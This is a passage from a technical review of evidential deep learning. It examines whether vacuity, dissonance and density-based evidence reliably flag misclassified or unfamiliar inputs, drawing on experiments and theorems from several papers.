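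### The 2018 experiments

The claim that vacuity works as a warning sign goes back to experiments by Sensoy and colleagues using LeNet, a small image-recognition network. In their simplest demonstration, they rotated an image of the digit 1. The softmax version confidently misclassified it, first as a 2 and then, at larger angles, as a 5. In the evidential version, the class probabilities dropped sharply after about 50 degrees and the vacuity rose. This is the desired behaviour, because the network had learned only from upright digits, but the demonstration involves a single image.

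A second experiment tested whether discarding high-vacuity predictions raises accuracy. Sensoy and colleagues trained one network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and another on five classes of CIFAR-10: dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. With every prediction kept, the evidential networks were 99.3% accurate on MNIST and 83% on CIFAR-10, against 99.4% and 76% for softmax networks and 99.5% and 84% for dropout. Switching to evidential networks therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. Sensoy and colleagues then discarded every prediction whose vacuity exceeded a threshold. As they lowered the threshold, the accuracy of the remaining predictions rose on both datasets, reaching 100% on MNIST.

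This is direct evidence that predictions with low vacuity were more likely to be correct on familiar kinds of images. But the plot shows accuracy at each threshold without showing coverage, the share of images the system still classifies. An accuracy of 99.3% on MNIST's 10,000 test images means about 70 mistakes, and a system that rejects 100 images to remove them is far more useful than one that rejects 5,000. The experiment also doesn't compare vacuity with any other score. Rejecting the predictions with the highest entropy might have worked as well or better, especially because the KL regularizer tends to make vacuity and entropy rank images similarly.

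In the remaining tests, Sensoy and colleagues used images from classes the networks had not been trained on. They tested the digit network on letters from the notMNIST dataset, and the five-class network on the other five CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer. Any answer to these images is wrong, so a good network should be uncertain about all of them. The evidential networks came closer to maximum uncertainty than softmax, dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over their weights.

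However, Sensoy and colleagues scored every model in these comparisons by predictive entropy "to be fair", because the other methods have no vacuity. They also used entropy in their adversarial test. The results therefore support evidential training but don't test the vacuity score. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, a paper that builds on the method, makes the same observation about the 2018 work.

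High entropy on the letters doesn't establish that vacuity was high too, because plentiful evidence spread evenly over the classes also gives the maximum entropy. High vacuity does guarantee high entropy. With ten classes, a vacuity of 0.9 means an entropy of at least 2.27, close to the maximum of 2.30. The plots also cover only the unfamiliar images, so they don't show how much the scores of letters and digits overlapped, which is what matters for setting a threshold.

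### Vacuity for the unfamiliar, dissonance for the ambiguous

Later proponents used vacuity more narrowly. Jøsang and colleagues had defined vacuity and dissonance as separate characteristics of an opinion, and researchers working on neural networks used each to identify a different kind of input. Zhao, Ou and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets a truck whose white side is hard to tell from a bright sky. Vacuity should be high if the car's network has never encountered such a truck, because evidence is missing. Dissonance should be high if the truck looks partly like one known type and partly like another, because the evidence conflicts.

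Shi and colleagues put the distinction to work in active learning, in which a system chooses the examples that human annotators label next. Early on, when whole regions of the data have no labels, they want the system to choose examples with high vacuity. Later, once it has a rough idea of every class, it should choose examples with high dissonance, which lie near the boundaries between classes. Their system always selects the unlabelled example with the highest value of

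dissonance + β × vacuity

and the weight β shrinks as labelling proceeds.

The first test used artificial data with three classes of points in a plane. Each class had a large cluster of 750 points and a distant small cluster of 50. A softmax network trained on nine labelled points confidently misclassified all three small clusters, so a search for high entropy would have missed them. A plain evidential network wrongly gave the small clusters low vacuity, and it wrongly gave high dissonance to places where no nearby data could conflict.

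Shi and colleagues therefore changed the training. Their method finds unlabelled examples that resemble many other unlabelled examples but few labelled ones, and adds the network's total evidence on them to the loss. Training then lowers the evidence, and so raises the vacuity, in regions that the labels don't cover. The method needs no extra labels, but it does need the unlabelled data in advance.

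They then tested the system on MNIST, notMNIST and CIFAR-10, starting with labels for only five to eight of the ten classes and adding one label at a time. The system found examples of the missing classes at least about 20% faster than alternatives including entropy, random choice and a plain evidential network scored by vacuity and dissonance. The comparison with the plain evidential network suggests that much of the benefit came from the changed training.

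A further experiment kept the training fixed and varied only the score used to choose which examples to label. On MNIST with five classes missing, choosing by vacuity alone raised accuracy quickly at first but then levelled off, while choosing by dissonance alone started slowly and ended higher. Entropy fell roughly in between. This is good evidence that vacuity and dissonance select different examples and are useful at different stages. It is weaker evidence that they can flag unreliable predictions, because the most informative example to label need not be the one the network is most likely to get wrong.

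### Testing the two scores against each other

*Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* tests the division of labour more directly, though not on images. In three of its datasets, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the items are scientific papers linked by citations, and the network predicts each paper's topic. For the first task, the bad cases were papers that the network misclassified. For the second, they were papers on topics that the researchers had withheld from training. The table gives each score's AUROC.

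| Dataset | Bad cases | Vacuity | Dissonance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Mistakes | 0.706 | 0.824 | 0.777 |
| Citeseer | Mistakes | 0.654 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Pubmed | Mistakes | 0.641 | 0.733 | 0.707 |
| Cora | Unfamiliar topics | 0.876 | 0.755 | 0.848 |
| Citeseer | Unfamiliar topics | 0.848 | 0.552 | 0.740 |
| Pubmed | Unfamiliar topics | 0.746 | 0.679 | 0.722 |

On every dataset, dissonance is the best of the three scores at finding mistakes and the worst at finding unfamiliar topics, and the reverse is true of vacuity. Entropy, which rises with both missing and conflicting evidence, comes second on both tasks. Vacuity still ranks mistakes better than chance, so some mistakes go with missing evidence. But even the entropy of an ordinary softmax network, at 0.796 on Cora, found mistakes better than vacuity did.

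The network that produced these figures had additional training, in which it learned to match evidence totals calculated for each paper. Each labelled paper adds evidence for its own topic to every other paper's totals, and it adds less the more citation links separate the two. Papers far from any labelled one should therefore get high vacuity.

A plain evidential network gave almost the same results for detecting mistakes, with 0.702 for vacuity and 0.815 for dissonance on Cora. The plain network was much less dependable at detecting unfamiliar classes. On two Amazon product datasets, its vacuity scored 0.634 and 0.532, the second barely better than chance, while its dissonance scored 0.781 and 0.701. Vacuity was the better score for unfamiliar items on these datasets only with the full method, which ties evidence to distance from the labelled data during training. It then reached 0.934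 and 0.823.

*Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* finds a similar pattern with images. Its network, WENN, is trained alongside a second network that generates artificial unfamiliar images, using a loss that falls as WENN's vacuity on those images rises. Before this joint training, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a vacuity of only about 0.2 on arbitrary inputs. Afterwards, vacuity separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.995.

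WENN's entropy scored 0.986 on the same task, while the entropy of a plain evidential network scored 0.750. So most of the improvement came from training on artificial unfamiliar images, and switching from entropy to vacuity added a little more.

The CIFAR-10 test images that WENN misclassified had extremely low vacuity, like the images it classified correctly, but high dissonance. This is the clearest evidence that the two measures detect different problems. WENN had learned to assign high vacuity only to images from outside its training classes, so a vacuity threshold would have missed nearly all of its errors on images from within them.

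### What vacuity alone should miss

On this view, a vacuity threshold should miss errors that come from ambiguity even when the network is working perfectly, because vacuity does not depend on how the evidence is divided among the classes. Flagging both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs requires a second score, such as dissonance, with its own threshold.

Proponents disagree about whether vacuity should be high for misclassified images. Sensoy and colleagues designed the KL regularizer to raise vacuity on images that the network cannot classify, and their rejection experiment depends on mistakes having high vacuity. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* criticizes earlier evidential networks for giving misclassified CIFAR-10 images as much uncertainty as unfamiliar ones, because a user then cannot tell the two apart, and its loss omits the KL regularizer.

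Zhao and colleagues, including Lance Kaplan, a co-inventor of evidential deep learning, attribute the difference to training. The KL regularizer raises uncertainty near the boundaries between classes, but not necessarily far from the training data. They add a loss term that raises vacuity on examples known to be unfamiliar. In a test with points in a plane, they placed such examples at the bottom left and bottom right. Vacuity rose across the whole bottom but not at the top or sides, where it should also have been high.

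The rejection results of 2018 and the low vacuity of WENN's mistakes are compatible because the networks were trained with different losses. Vacuity was calculated as K/S in both cases, but it tracked errors under the 2018 loss and hardly at all under WENN's. An engineer therefore needs to know which loss a network was trained with before interpreting its vacuity.

### How widely researchers use it

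Evidential deep learning is now used well beyond digit recognition. Gao and colleagues survey applications in computer vision, language processing, systems that combine several kinds of data, autonomous driving, recognition tasks with unknown classes, and the sciences. Examples include staging liver fibrosis, assessing mammograms, navigating with laser scanners and classifying particles in physics. Gao and colleagues attribute the method's popularity to its simplicity, efficiency and ease of interpretation. These are reasons to try it, but they don't show that its warnings are accurate.

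The survey's summary of about 40 applications also shows that researchers rarely pair vacuity with dissonance, the score meant to catch ambiguous inputs. Roughly two thirds of the applications compute uncertainty as vacuity (K/S), and only three of those also compute dissonance. Fewer than half use the KL regularizer, which would make vacuity respond to ambiguous inputs but which Gao and colleagues judge unsuitable for most tasks. Many systems therefore have neither dissonance nor the regularizer, although most add other loss terms of their own.

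Gao and colleagues also call it "somewhat arbitrary" to make epistemic uncertainty inversely proportional to total evidence, as in K/S. They think this doesn't follow from the fundamental principles of subjective logic and often isn't very effective in practice. The claim about subjective logic needs some qualification, because K/S is subjective logic's own formula, W/S, with W set to the number of classes.

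## The objection that vacuity reflects a training setting

Vacuity should be low where a network has plenty of evidence and high where it has little. Critics reply that an ideally trained network would have the same vacuity on all inputs like the training data, and that this value would depend on λ, the weight of the KL regularizer, which the engineer chooses before training. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) prove the central theorem, which concerns the output that minimizes the training loss, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*

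### The best possible output

The theorem covers losses that combine fit to the labels with a KL regularizer. In the simplest case, expected cross-entropy measures the fit, and the regularizer compares the predicted Dirichlet distribution, including the evidence for the true class, with the uniform one.

Let η_k be the true probability that an input belongs to class k. For a clear photograph of a frog, η is 1 for "frog" and 0 for everything else. For a sloppy digit that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, η is 0.5 for each. Averaged over the labels that the input could have, the loss is

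L = E[−Σ_k η_k log p_k] + λ × KL(predicted Dirichlet, uniform Dirichlet)

where E is the average over the predicted Dirichlet distribution. The first term favours more evidence for the likely classes, and the second favours less evidence overall. Four steps show where they balance:

1. Divide the loss by λ and write ν for 1/λ. This leaves the minimum where it was.
2. Absorb the first term into the KL divergence. Apart from a constant, the loss is now the divergence between the predicted distribution and one whose density is proportional to the product of the terms p_k^(ν η_k).
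3. Recognize that second distribution as a Dirichlet with parameters α_k = 1 + ν η_k.
4. Since a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, this Dirichlet is the best possible output.

The true probabilities η_k sum to 1, so the total evidence is ν, S is K + ν and the vacuity is

u = K / (K + ν)

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, derive the same target from a statistical model and state this formula for vacuity. It contains neither the input nor the size of the training set. For ten classes, it gives these values:

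| λ | ν | Vacuity | Predicted probability of the true class on a clear image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With ν = 100, the ideal network outputs 100 units of evidence for a clear 4, and 50 units each for 4 and 9 when the digit is ambiguous. Both images have a vacuity of 0.09. A 7 with an unusual crossbar would too, even if the training set contains five such 7s and 5,000 ordinary ones. Predictive entropy would still separate the clear digit from the ambiguous one. But because vacuity is the same for all familiar inputs, it would distinguish the network's mistakes on them from its correct predictions no better than chance.

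Shen and colleagues show that several methods with different justifications share this target. Belief Matching, derived from a technique for approximating Bayesian calculations, uses exactly the loss above. Posterior Networks replace the KL regularizer with a reward for a spread-out Dirichlet distribution, but the two terms differ only by a constant. Prior Networks set the target explicitly. For each labelled image, the network is trained to match a Dirichlet distribution with ν units of evidence on the labelled class, where ν is usually 100 or 1,000.

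### Why more data makes no difference

The evidence formulas come from drawing balls from an urn, where the total evidence is the number of balls drawn. The statistical model that Carlotti and colleagues describe shows that the training loss works differently. In effect, each training image has its own urn, and the observer draws one ball from it, the label, and counts that ball ν times. Two photographs are almost never identical, so an urn almost never yields a second ball.

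Someone who draws 5,000 balls from one urn has 5,000 units of evidence about it, but 5,000 similar photographs count as 5,000 separate urns with ν units each. The network does apply what it learns from one photograph to similar ones, which improves its predicted probabilities, but the target for each photograph's total evidence stays at ν.

Vacuity is also the same whether the network learns the true probabilities or memorizes its training labels, because the total output is the same. If the network memorizes the label 4 for an ambiguous digit, the loss trains it to output ν units for 4 and none for 9.

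The setting also affects estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. Evidential methods often compute this as the average entropy of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. For a fair coin, the correct value is ln 2, or 0.69, but the ideal output gives 0.58 when λ is 0.5 and 0.67 when λ is 0.05. Shen and colleagues also found this dependence on λ in networks trained on real images.

### Checks on trained networks

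Shen and colleagues trained several kinds of evidential network on training sets of different sizes, then measured accuracy and average epistemic uncertainty on held-out images. Accuracy rose with more data, but the uncertainty stayed almost constant and never approached zero. They found a similar result with synthetic two-dimensional data.

They measured uncertainty by mutual information rather than vacuity. But the two shrink at the same rate when S is large, so a flat curve suggests that the total evidence was not growing with the data.

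Carlotti and colleagues tested vacuity itself. They drew 100,000 points in a plane from two round clusters, one for each class, whose centres were about ten standard deviations apart. A small network could therefore classify the points almost perfectly. They trained it with six values of ν and computed the average vacuity on the training points:

| ν | Vacuity from the formula, 2/(2 + ν) | Measured average |
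|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.287 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 50 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Each class had about 50,000 examples, but the network output between 1 and 500 units of evidence, depending on ν. The standard deviation of vacuity across points never exceeded about 0.002. Points on the sparse edge of a cluster must therefore have had nearly the same vacuity as points in its dense centre.

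This test clearly confirms the formula, but under conditions chosen to suit it. The classes hardly overlap, the regularizer includes the evidence for the true class, and the measurements cover only training points. The test uses a single sample size, so it cannot show how uncertainty changes with more data. The evidence that uncertainty fails to fall comes from Shen and colleagues' curves.

### Why labels cannot teach the right amount of uncertainty

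Before the fixed-target theorem, other researchers had questioned whether minimizing a loss could ever produce a trustworthy distribution over class probabilities. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that a dataset's labels provide information about the true class probabilities, but no dataset contains a correct value for epistemic uncertainty, because that depends on what the learner knows.

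They require that epistemic uncertainty fall as the training set grows, and that the predicted distribution shrink to a single list of probabilities with unlimited data. Without a regularizer, the expected cross-entropy violates the first requirement. Suppose a coin lands heads once. The loss is lowest for a distribution concentrated entirely on "this coin always lands heads", so a single toss removes all uncertainty.

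Bengs and colleagues also argued that a large λ violates the second requirement and a very small one violates the first. Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which assign an entropy of 0 to a distribution concentrated on a single point when the correct value is minus infinity. With the correct value, the regularizer penalizes such a distribution infinitely, so it can't be the best output for any λ above zero.

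Correcting the error invalidates the claim about very small λ but strengthens the claim about large λ. Every λ above zero violates the second requirement, because the fixed target has the same width however much data there is.

In a later paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) examine whether some other loss might work. They start from proper scoring rules, such as cross-entropy, which are losses that a forecaster minimizes on average by reporting honest probabilities. For example, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% does best by reporting 70%. Bengs et al. extend this idea to forecasts that are distributions over probabilities and conclude that no loss seems to have the corresponding property.

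For example, one observer may be certain that a coin is fair, while another considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both expect heads with probability 0.5 on the next toss. If a loss depends only on the reported distribution and the result of that toss, any given report has the same expected loss for both observers. The same reports are therefore best for both, so the loss can't make each observer do strictly best by reporting their own belief.

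Two tosses of the same coin would distinguish the beliefs, since the first observer assigns two heads a probability of 1/4 and the second assigns 1/3. But classification datasets usually have one label per image, which corresponds to a single toss.

Shen and colleagues consider the 2023 result limited in scope because some methods train the network to match a whole target distribution, such as one obtained from many separately trained networks. Those methods are an exception, but the result still applies to the standard evidential losses, which are computed from one output and one label, as in the coin example.

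### Comparing the output with resampled data

If a dataset contains no correct value for epistemic uncertainty, critics need another standard of comparison. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose one based on resampling in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* One would draw many training sets of the same size from the same source and train an ordinary classifier on each. The classifiers would predict somewhat different probabilities for a given input, and the spread of these predictions would show how much the answer depends on the particular training data. Jürgens and colleagues call the distribution of these predictions the reference distribution.

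They prove that for any data source, some values of λ give an ideal output that differs from the reference distribution. In their experiments, evidential methods also failed to match the reference distribution. Shen and colleagues' theorem strengthens the result because it gives the exact ideal output for each λ.

The simplest case is N tosses of a fair coin, with the observed share of heads as the ordinary prediction. Across repeated datasets, this prediction has a variance of 1/(4N). The fixed target has a variance of 1/(4(ν + 3)), so the two agree only if ν = N − 3. With 100 tosses, ν = 97 gives the correct standard deviation, 0.05. With 10,000 tosses, the correct standard deviation is 0.005, but training with the same ν would still push the network toward 0.05.

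An engineer could increase ν as the training set grows. Vacuity would then fall, but equally for common and rare kinds of image. Carlotti and colleagues therefore propose replacing the single ν with an estimate of how much training data lies near each input.

Jürgens and colleagues also distinguish absolute from relative uncertainty. Many applications only need to know which of two inputs is more uncertain, and a score can rank inputs correctly even if its values have no meaning. Evidential outputs could therefore differ from the reference distribution and still rank inputs well. The constant-vacuity formula is more damaging because it also rules out ranking familiar inputs by vacuity.

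### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes a network flexible enough to produce the ideal output for every input, and training that finds that output. Real networks fall short, and their vacuities vary. On the citation datasets described earlier, vacuity ranked mistakes somewhat better than chance, which a constant score could not do.

The theorem doesn't rule out useful variation of this kind. Training might bring the evidence up to ν on common images but leave it lower on rare ones, because rare images contribute little to the total loss. Vacuity would then be higher where data were scarce, as its proponents want. However, this would be a by-product of incomplete training. Removing the difference would still reduce the loss, so a larger network or longer training could make vacuity less informative.

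The theorem also does not cover unfamiliar inputs, except where a method trains on examples of them. Shen and colleagues accept that evidential networks can be useful for detecting OOD inputs, although they compare them with an existing energy-based detector rather than with a measure of knowledge.

Another possible reply is that critics define epistemic uncertainty too narrowly. Young's counterexample showed that more training data may not reduce ignorance if it is the wrong kind. But the critics' argument is about data from the same source as the inputs in question. With enough of that data, an observer could learn the true class probabilities of familiar inputs, so uncertainty about those probabilities should disappear.

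### The original loss behaves differently

The loss that Sensoy and colleagues chose in 2018 differs from the one in the derivation in two ways that affect the result. It measures fit by squared error rather than cross-entropy, and its KL regularizer does not penalize evidence for the true class.

Shen and colleagues include a squared-error loss in their general theorem. Under that loss, the ideal distribution over class probabilities is still fixed, but it is no longer a Dirichlet, and they give no simple formula for it. They also write the 2018 regularizer as if it penalized all evidence. Carlotti and colleagues also penalize all evidence, and they combine that penalty with expected cross-entropy. The constant-vacuity formula therefore doesn't apply directly to the original method.

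The table shows how much this matters when there are three classes. It gives the calculated vacuity that minimizes the average loss on a clear image, whose label is certain, and on an ambiguous image, which is equally likely to belong to either of two classes.

| Fit to labels | KL regularizer | λ | Clear image | Ambiguous image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cross-entropy | Full | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
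| Expected cross-entropy | Full | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Squared error | Original | 1 | Approaches 0 | 0.86 |
| Squared error | Original | 0.1 | Approaches 0 | 0.40 |

More evidence for the true class of a clear image always lowers the original loss, so the ideal vacuity for such an image is zero. In practice, the evidence on clear images depends on how long and how effectively the network trains. On the ambiguous image, the regularizer penalizes evidence for the other likely class as misleading, which keeps the vacuity high.

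Vacuity under the original loss can therefore vary between familiar inputs, but in this calculation it tracks ambiguity, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The value for the ambiguous image still depends heavily on λ. None of the values depends on the number of training images, because that number doesn't appear in the average loss.

For the 2018 method, the objection is therefore wrong that vacuity takes a single constant value, but its claim that vacuity is insensitive to the amount of data still stands. Memorization would also remove the difference in vacuity between the two images. A network that has memorized one label for the ambiguous image can lower its loss by treating that image as a clear one, and its vacuity on the image then approaches zero too.

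### Vacuity as distributional uncertainty

Liu and colleagues accept much of the critics' mathematics but defend evidential deep learning as a form of generalized Bayesian inference, in which an observer chooses how much weight to give each observation. Ordinary Bayesian updating adds one unit to a class's Dirichlet parameter for each observed label. The generalized version adds τ units, where τ plays the same role as ν. On this interpretation, λ = 1/τ expresses how much the observer trusts each label relative to the prior, and the training loss measures how far the network's output is from the updated distribution.

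The defence also renames what vacuity measures. A full Bayesian prediction would include three sources of uncertainty: noise in the labels, uncertainty about the class probabilities for a given input and network, and uncertainty about the network's weights. Liu and colleagues call the second "distributional" and reserve "epistemic" for the third. They argue that vacuity measures distributional uncertainty. An evidential network has only one set of weights, so it leaves out uncertainty about them. Liu and colleagues agree with Bengs, Shen and their colleagues that evidential methods do not reduce epistemic uncertainty to zero even with unlimited data.

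This gives λ a meaning, but it doesn't explain why vacuity should not depend on the amount of data. If an observer sees n labels generated by the same class probabilities and counts each one τ times, generalized updating gives a total of τn units of evidence. Vacuity should then fall as n grows, whatever the value of τ. The evidential loss doesn't add up evidence this way, because it compares each output with an update from a single label. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can learn a different amount of evidence for each input, but with a fixed prior, the target total in their loss is τ for every input.

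The change of name doesn't answer the objection either. Shen and colleagues also use the term "distributional uncertainty", but they regard it as a kind of epistemic uncertainty that should vanish on familiar inputs as data accumulates. With unlimited relevant data, the class probabilities of a familiar input would be known, so it is hard to see what the remaining width of the Dirichlet distribution would represent.

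Liu and colleagues' method, generalized evidential deep learning, restores the full KL regularizer because exempting the true class from the penalty breaks the Bayesian interpretation. It is therefore closer than the 2018 method to the assumptions of the fixed-target theorem. It also lets the prior weight change with the evidence and adjusts τ during training, so the formula K/(K + ν) doesn't give its vacuity exactly. The schedule for τ still contains a constant that the engineer must choose.

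To support their interpretation, Liu and colleagues compared vacuity with mutual information and with the variance of the predicted Dirichlet distribution. All three fell as S increased on the standard handwritten-digit dataset and on CIFAR-10. This agreement is weak evidence because all three are calculated from the same Dirichlet distribution and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/S. They would agree even if the network's S had nothing to do with what it had learned.

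In a second comparison, more relevant to practical use, Liu and colleagues tested the network on CIFAR-10 photographs degraded by snow, brightness changes, pixelation or noise. Vacuity rose as the damage became more severe, while the epistemic uncertainty estimated from an ensemble followed a different trend. A trained network's total evidence can therefore change when images differ from the training data, even though the loss sets the same target for total evidence on every familiar image.

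## Attempts to tie evidence to the training data

The constant-vacuity formula describes networks that learn how much evidence to output from the training loss alone. Some researchers accept that criticism of these networks but think vacuity can still measure missing evidence if something other than the loss sets the amount of evidence. They have tried setting it using estimates of the density of training data around an input, the disagreement between separately trained models, and exact counts of training examples.

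### Evidence from density

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, treat the size of the training set, N, as a budget of evidence that the network has to spread over all possible inputs. A Posterior Network computes evidence in three steps:

1. An encoder network converts the image into a short list of numbers, which is its position in a "latent space".
2. For each class c, a density model estimates how thickly the training images of that class cluster around this position, z.
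3. The evidence for the class is e_c = N_c × p(z | c), where N_c is the number of training images in the class and p(z | c) is the estimated density.

The Dirichlet parameters are e_c + 1, as in the 2018 method. With 5,000 training images of 4s, a position where the density of 4s is 0.02 gets 100 units of evidence for "4", and a position where it is 0.00001 gets 0.05 units. Each class's density must integrate to 1 over the latent space, so a high density near the training images forces a low density elsewhere. Vacuity should therefore rise away from the data, even though the network never trains on unfamiliar images.

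This evidence is still not a literal count. The number of training images near a position is N times the density times the size of the neighbourhood, and the formula leaves out the size. Halving the width of a six-dimensional latent space in every direction would multiply all the densities by 64 without adding any data.

The loss can also conflict with the budget. Charpentier and colleagues train the encoder and the density models together, using expected cross-entropy and a reward of weight 0.00001 for a spread-out Dirichlet distribution. The fixed-target theorem applies to this loss, and the ideal output under the loss assigns 100,000 units of evidence to each training image, regardless of how many there are. The density formula may prevent the network from reaching that target, but training still rewards an encoder that packs the training images tightly.

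The method worked very well on Sensorless Drive, a dataset with 49 measurements per example. Charpentier and colleagues withheld two of its eleven classes from training and tested whether total evidence separated them from the rest. The Posterior Network achieved an area under the precision–recall curve of 89 out of 100, compared with 51 for an ensemble. Without its density models, the Posterior Network's score fell to 31. These models add only 80 parameters per class.

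The results on CIFAR-10 photographs were less clear. The table compares scores based on the amount of evidence with the same network's top class probability, on the same 100-point scale. The unfamiliar images are photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

| Task | Evidence score | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar: house numbers | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| Unfamiliar: house numbers with wrongly scaled pixel values | 99.3 | 91.4 |
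| Correct versus incorrect predictions | 97.3 | 97.8 |

The evidence score was better only for the wrongly scaled images, which are extremely far from the training data. For ordinary house numbers, the top probability did better with all four encoder architectures in a further comparison. (For the last row, Charpentier and colleagues used the largest Dirichlet parameter instead of the total, so the row isn't a test of vacuity itself.)

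### Sample size times density

Carlotti and colleagues avoid the conflict with the loss by training the parts separately. Their method, density-informed pseudo-count EDL (DIP-EDL), combines an ordinary classifier, which estimates the class probabilities p(k | x), with one density model for the inputs, p(x). For n training examples, the Dirichlet parameters are

α_k = 1 + n × p(x) × p(k | x)

By Bayes' theorem, this is the same quantity as in a Posterior Network if both methods use the same space and their estimates are exact. In practice the estimates differ, and DIP-EDL needs one density model instead of one per class. The classifier can be any kind, including one that isn't a neural network.

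The class probabilities sum to 1, so the vacuity is

u = K / (K + n × p(x))

The term n × p(x), which varies from input to input, now replaces the constant ν in the critics' formula. Suppose for simplicity that n × p(x) equals the number of similar training images. For the training set with 5,000 ordinary 7s and five with an unusual crossbar, and with ten classes, vacuity is 0.002 for an ordinary 7 and 0.67 for a crossbar 7. Doubling the data lowers these values to 0.001 and 0.50. Vacuity now depends on the amount of data and on where the data are, as its proponents wanted.

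Carlotti and colleagues prove that the method is consistent. If the density model and the classifier both converge to the truth as n grows, the predicted Dirichlet distribution narrows to the true class probabilities of the input. Because the evidence grows in proportion to n, the 1 added to each class becomes negligible and the mean approaches p(k | x). The variance has n × p(x) in its denominator, so it shrinks to zero.

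This answers the objection that vacuity ignores the size of the training set. The proof shows less about rare inputs, because it would also work if n multiplied any other positive function of the input. Whether a 7 with a crossbar gets a suitably higher vacuity than an ordinary 7 depends on how good the density estimate is.

The implementation also departs from the formula. Image densities can be too small for a computer to represent, so Carlotti and colleagues rescale the log-densities to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training set. For CIFAR-10, with 40,000 training images, an image with an average log-density gets 40,000 units of evidence, and one ten standard deviations below average gets 1.8. The score can rank images by density, but its values aren't counts of similar training images, since the average image does not have 40,000 close neighbours.

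On MNIST, DIP-EDL reached 99.5% accuracy and separated digits from Japanese characters and from letters of other alphabets with an AUROC above 0.999. The CIFAR-10 results, with CIFAR-100 photographs and house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, are more informative:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 evidential method | 75% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Posterior Network | 82% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
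| DIP-EDL | 95% | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

DIP-EDL roughly matches an ensemble of five networks with a single pass. The comparison with the other two evidential methods is less fair because the 2018 method trained unstably, with accuracies that varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, and the Posterior Network used a different architecture.

Carlotti and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the classifier, the AUROCs on unfamiliar images stayed the same. Without the density model, every image had the same total evidence, so the AUROCs fell to 0.50. Detecting unfamiliar images therefore depends entirely on the density model, and an engineer could use its output directly as a warning score. The Dirichlet distribution separately pulls the predicted probabilities towards uniform where data are scarce.

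None of these experiments tests whether vacuity identifies the classifier's mistakes. An ambiguous digit in a dense region should still have low vacuity.

### When density estimates fail

A density-based score is only as good as its density model, and Shen and colleagues argue that such models can perform badly even with a moderate number of dimensions. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the Posterior Network was no better at detecting unfamiliar images than Belief Matching, which has no density model. The Natural Posterior Network, a successor that uses a single density for all classes, did much worse. With mutual information as the score, its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was 0.18, which means it usually rated them as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

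Reducing the number of dimensions causes a different problem. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network with a two-dimensional latent space, which they could plot. The density model gave high uncertainty to the empty regions, as intended. But the encoder placed unfamiliar images in the same regions as familiar ones, so they still received plenty of evidence. This problem, called feature collapse, arises because training an encoder to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to keep the information that would distinguish either from a house number. The budget of evidence doesn't prevent this, because it limits the total over the latent space, and any number of different images can share one position.

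The latent space therefore needs enough dimensions to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but few enough for the density model to handle. Charpentier and colleagues also found that performance fell when the latent space had too many dimensions. DIP-EDL's results show that a large number can still work. Its CIFAR-10 version used 640 features, limited how sharply they could change between similar images, and fitted a simple bell-shaped distribution to each class.

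DIP-EDL did less well on the spectra of stars, galaxies and quasars, with stars as the unfamiliar class. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.74 for an ensemble. Carlotti and colleagues attribute the moderate scores to spectral features that stars share with the other two classes and to limited training data, which made the density harder to estimate.

### Evidence from disagreement

Shen and colleagues attribute the problems with evidential networks to their use of a single model. When many trained models predict nearly the same probabilities for an image, the data largely determine the answer, but when the predictions vary widely, the answer depends on chance differences in training and the evidence should be low.

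Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, show how to convert disagreement into a Dirichlet distribution. They run every model on the image and choose the Dirichlet parameters that match the mean and variance of the predicted probabilities. For a class with mean probability m, a Dirichlet distribution has variance m(1 − m)/(S + 1), so

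S = m(1 − m)/variance − 1

Suppose there are three classes and the models give the leading class an average probability of 0.7. If the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.05, S is 83 and K/S is 0.04. If the standard deviation is 0.2, S is 4.25 and K/S is 0.71. If the models disagree even more, S can fall below 3 and K/S can exceed 1, because the calculation does not require the evidence to be positive.

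Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki report that this approach equals or beats evidential training in selective prediction. However, their score is the total variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which rises when the mean probabilities are evenly spread as well as when S is low, so it can catch ambiguous inputs that vacuity misses. Their method also must run the whole ensemble for every new input.

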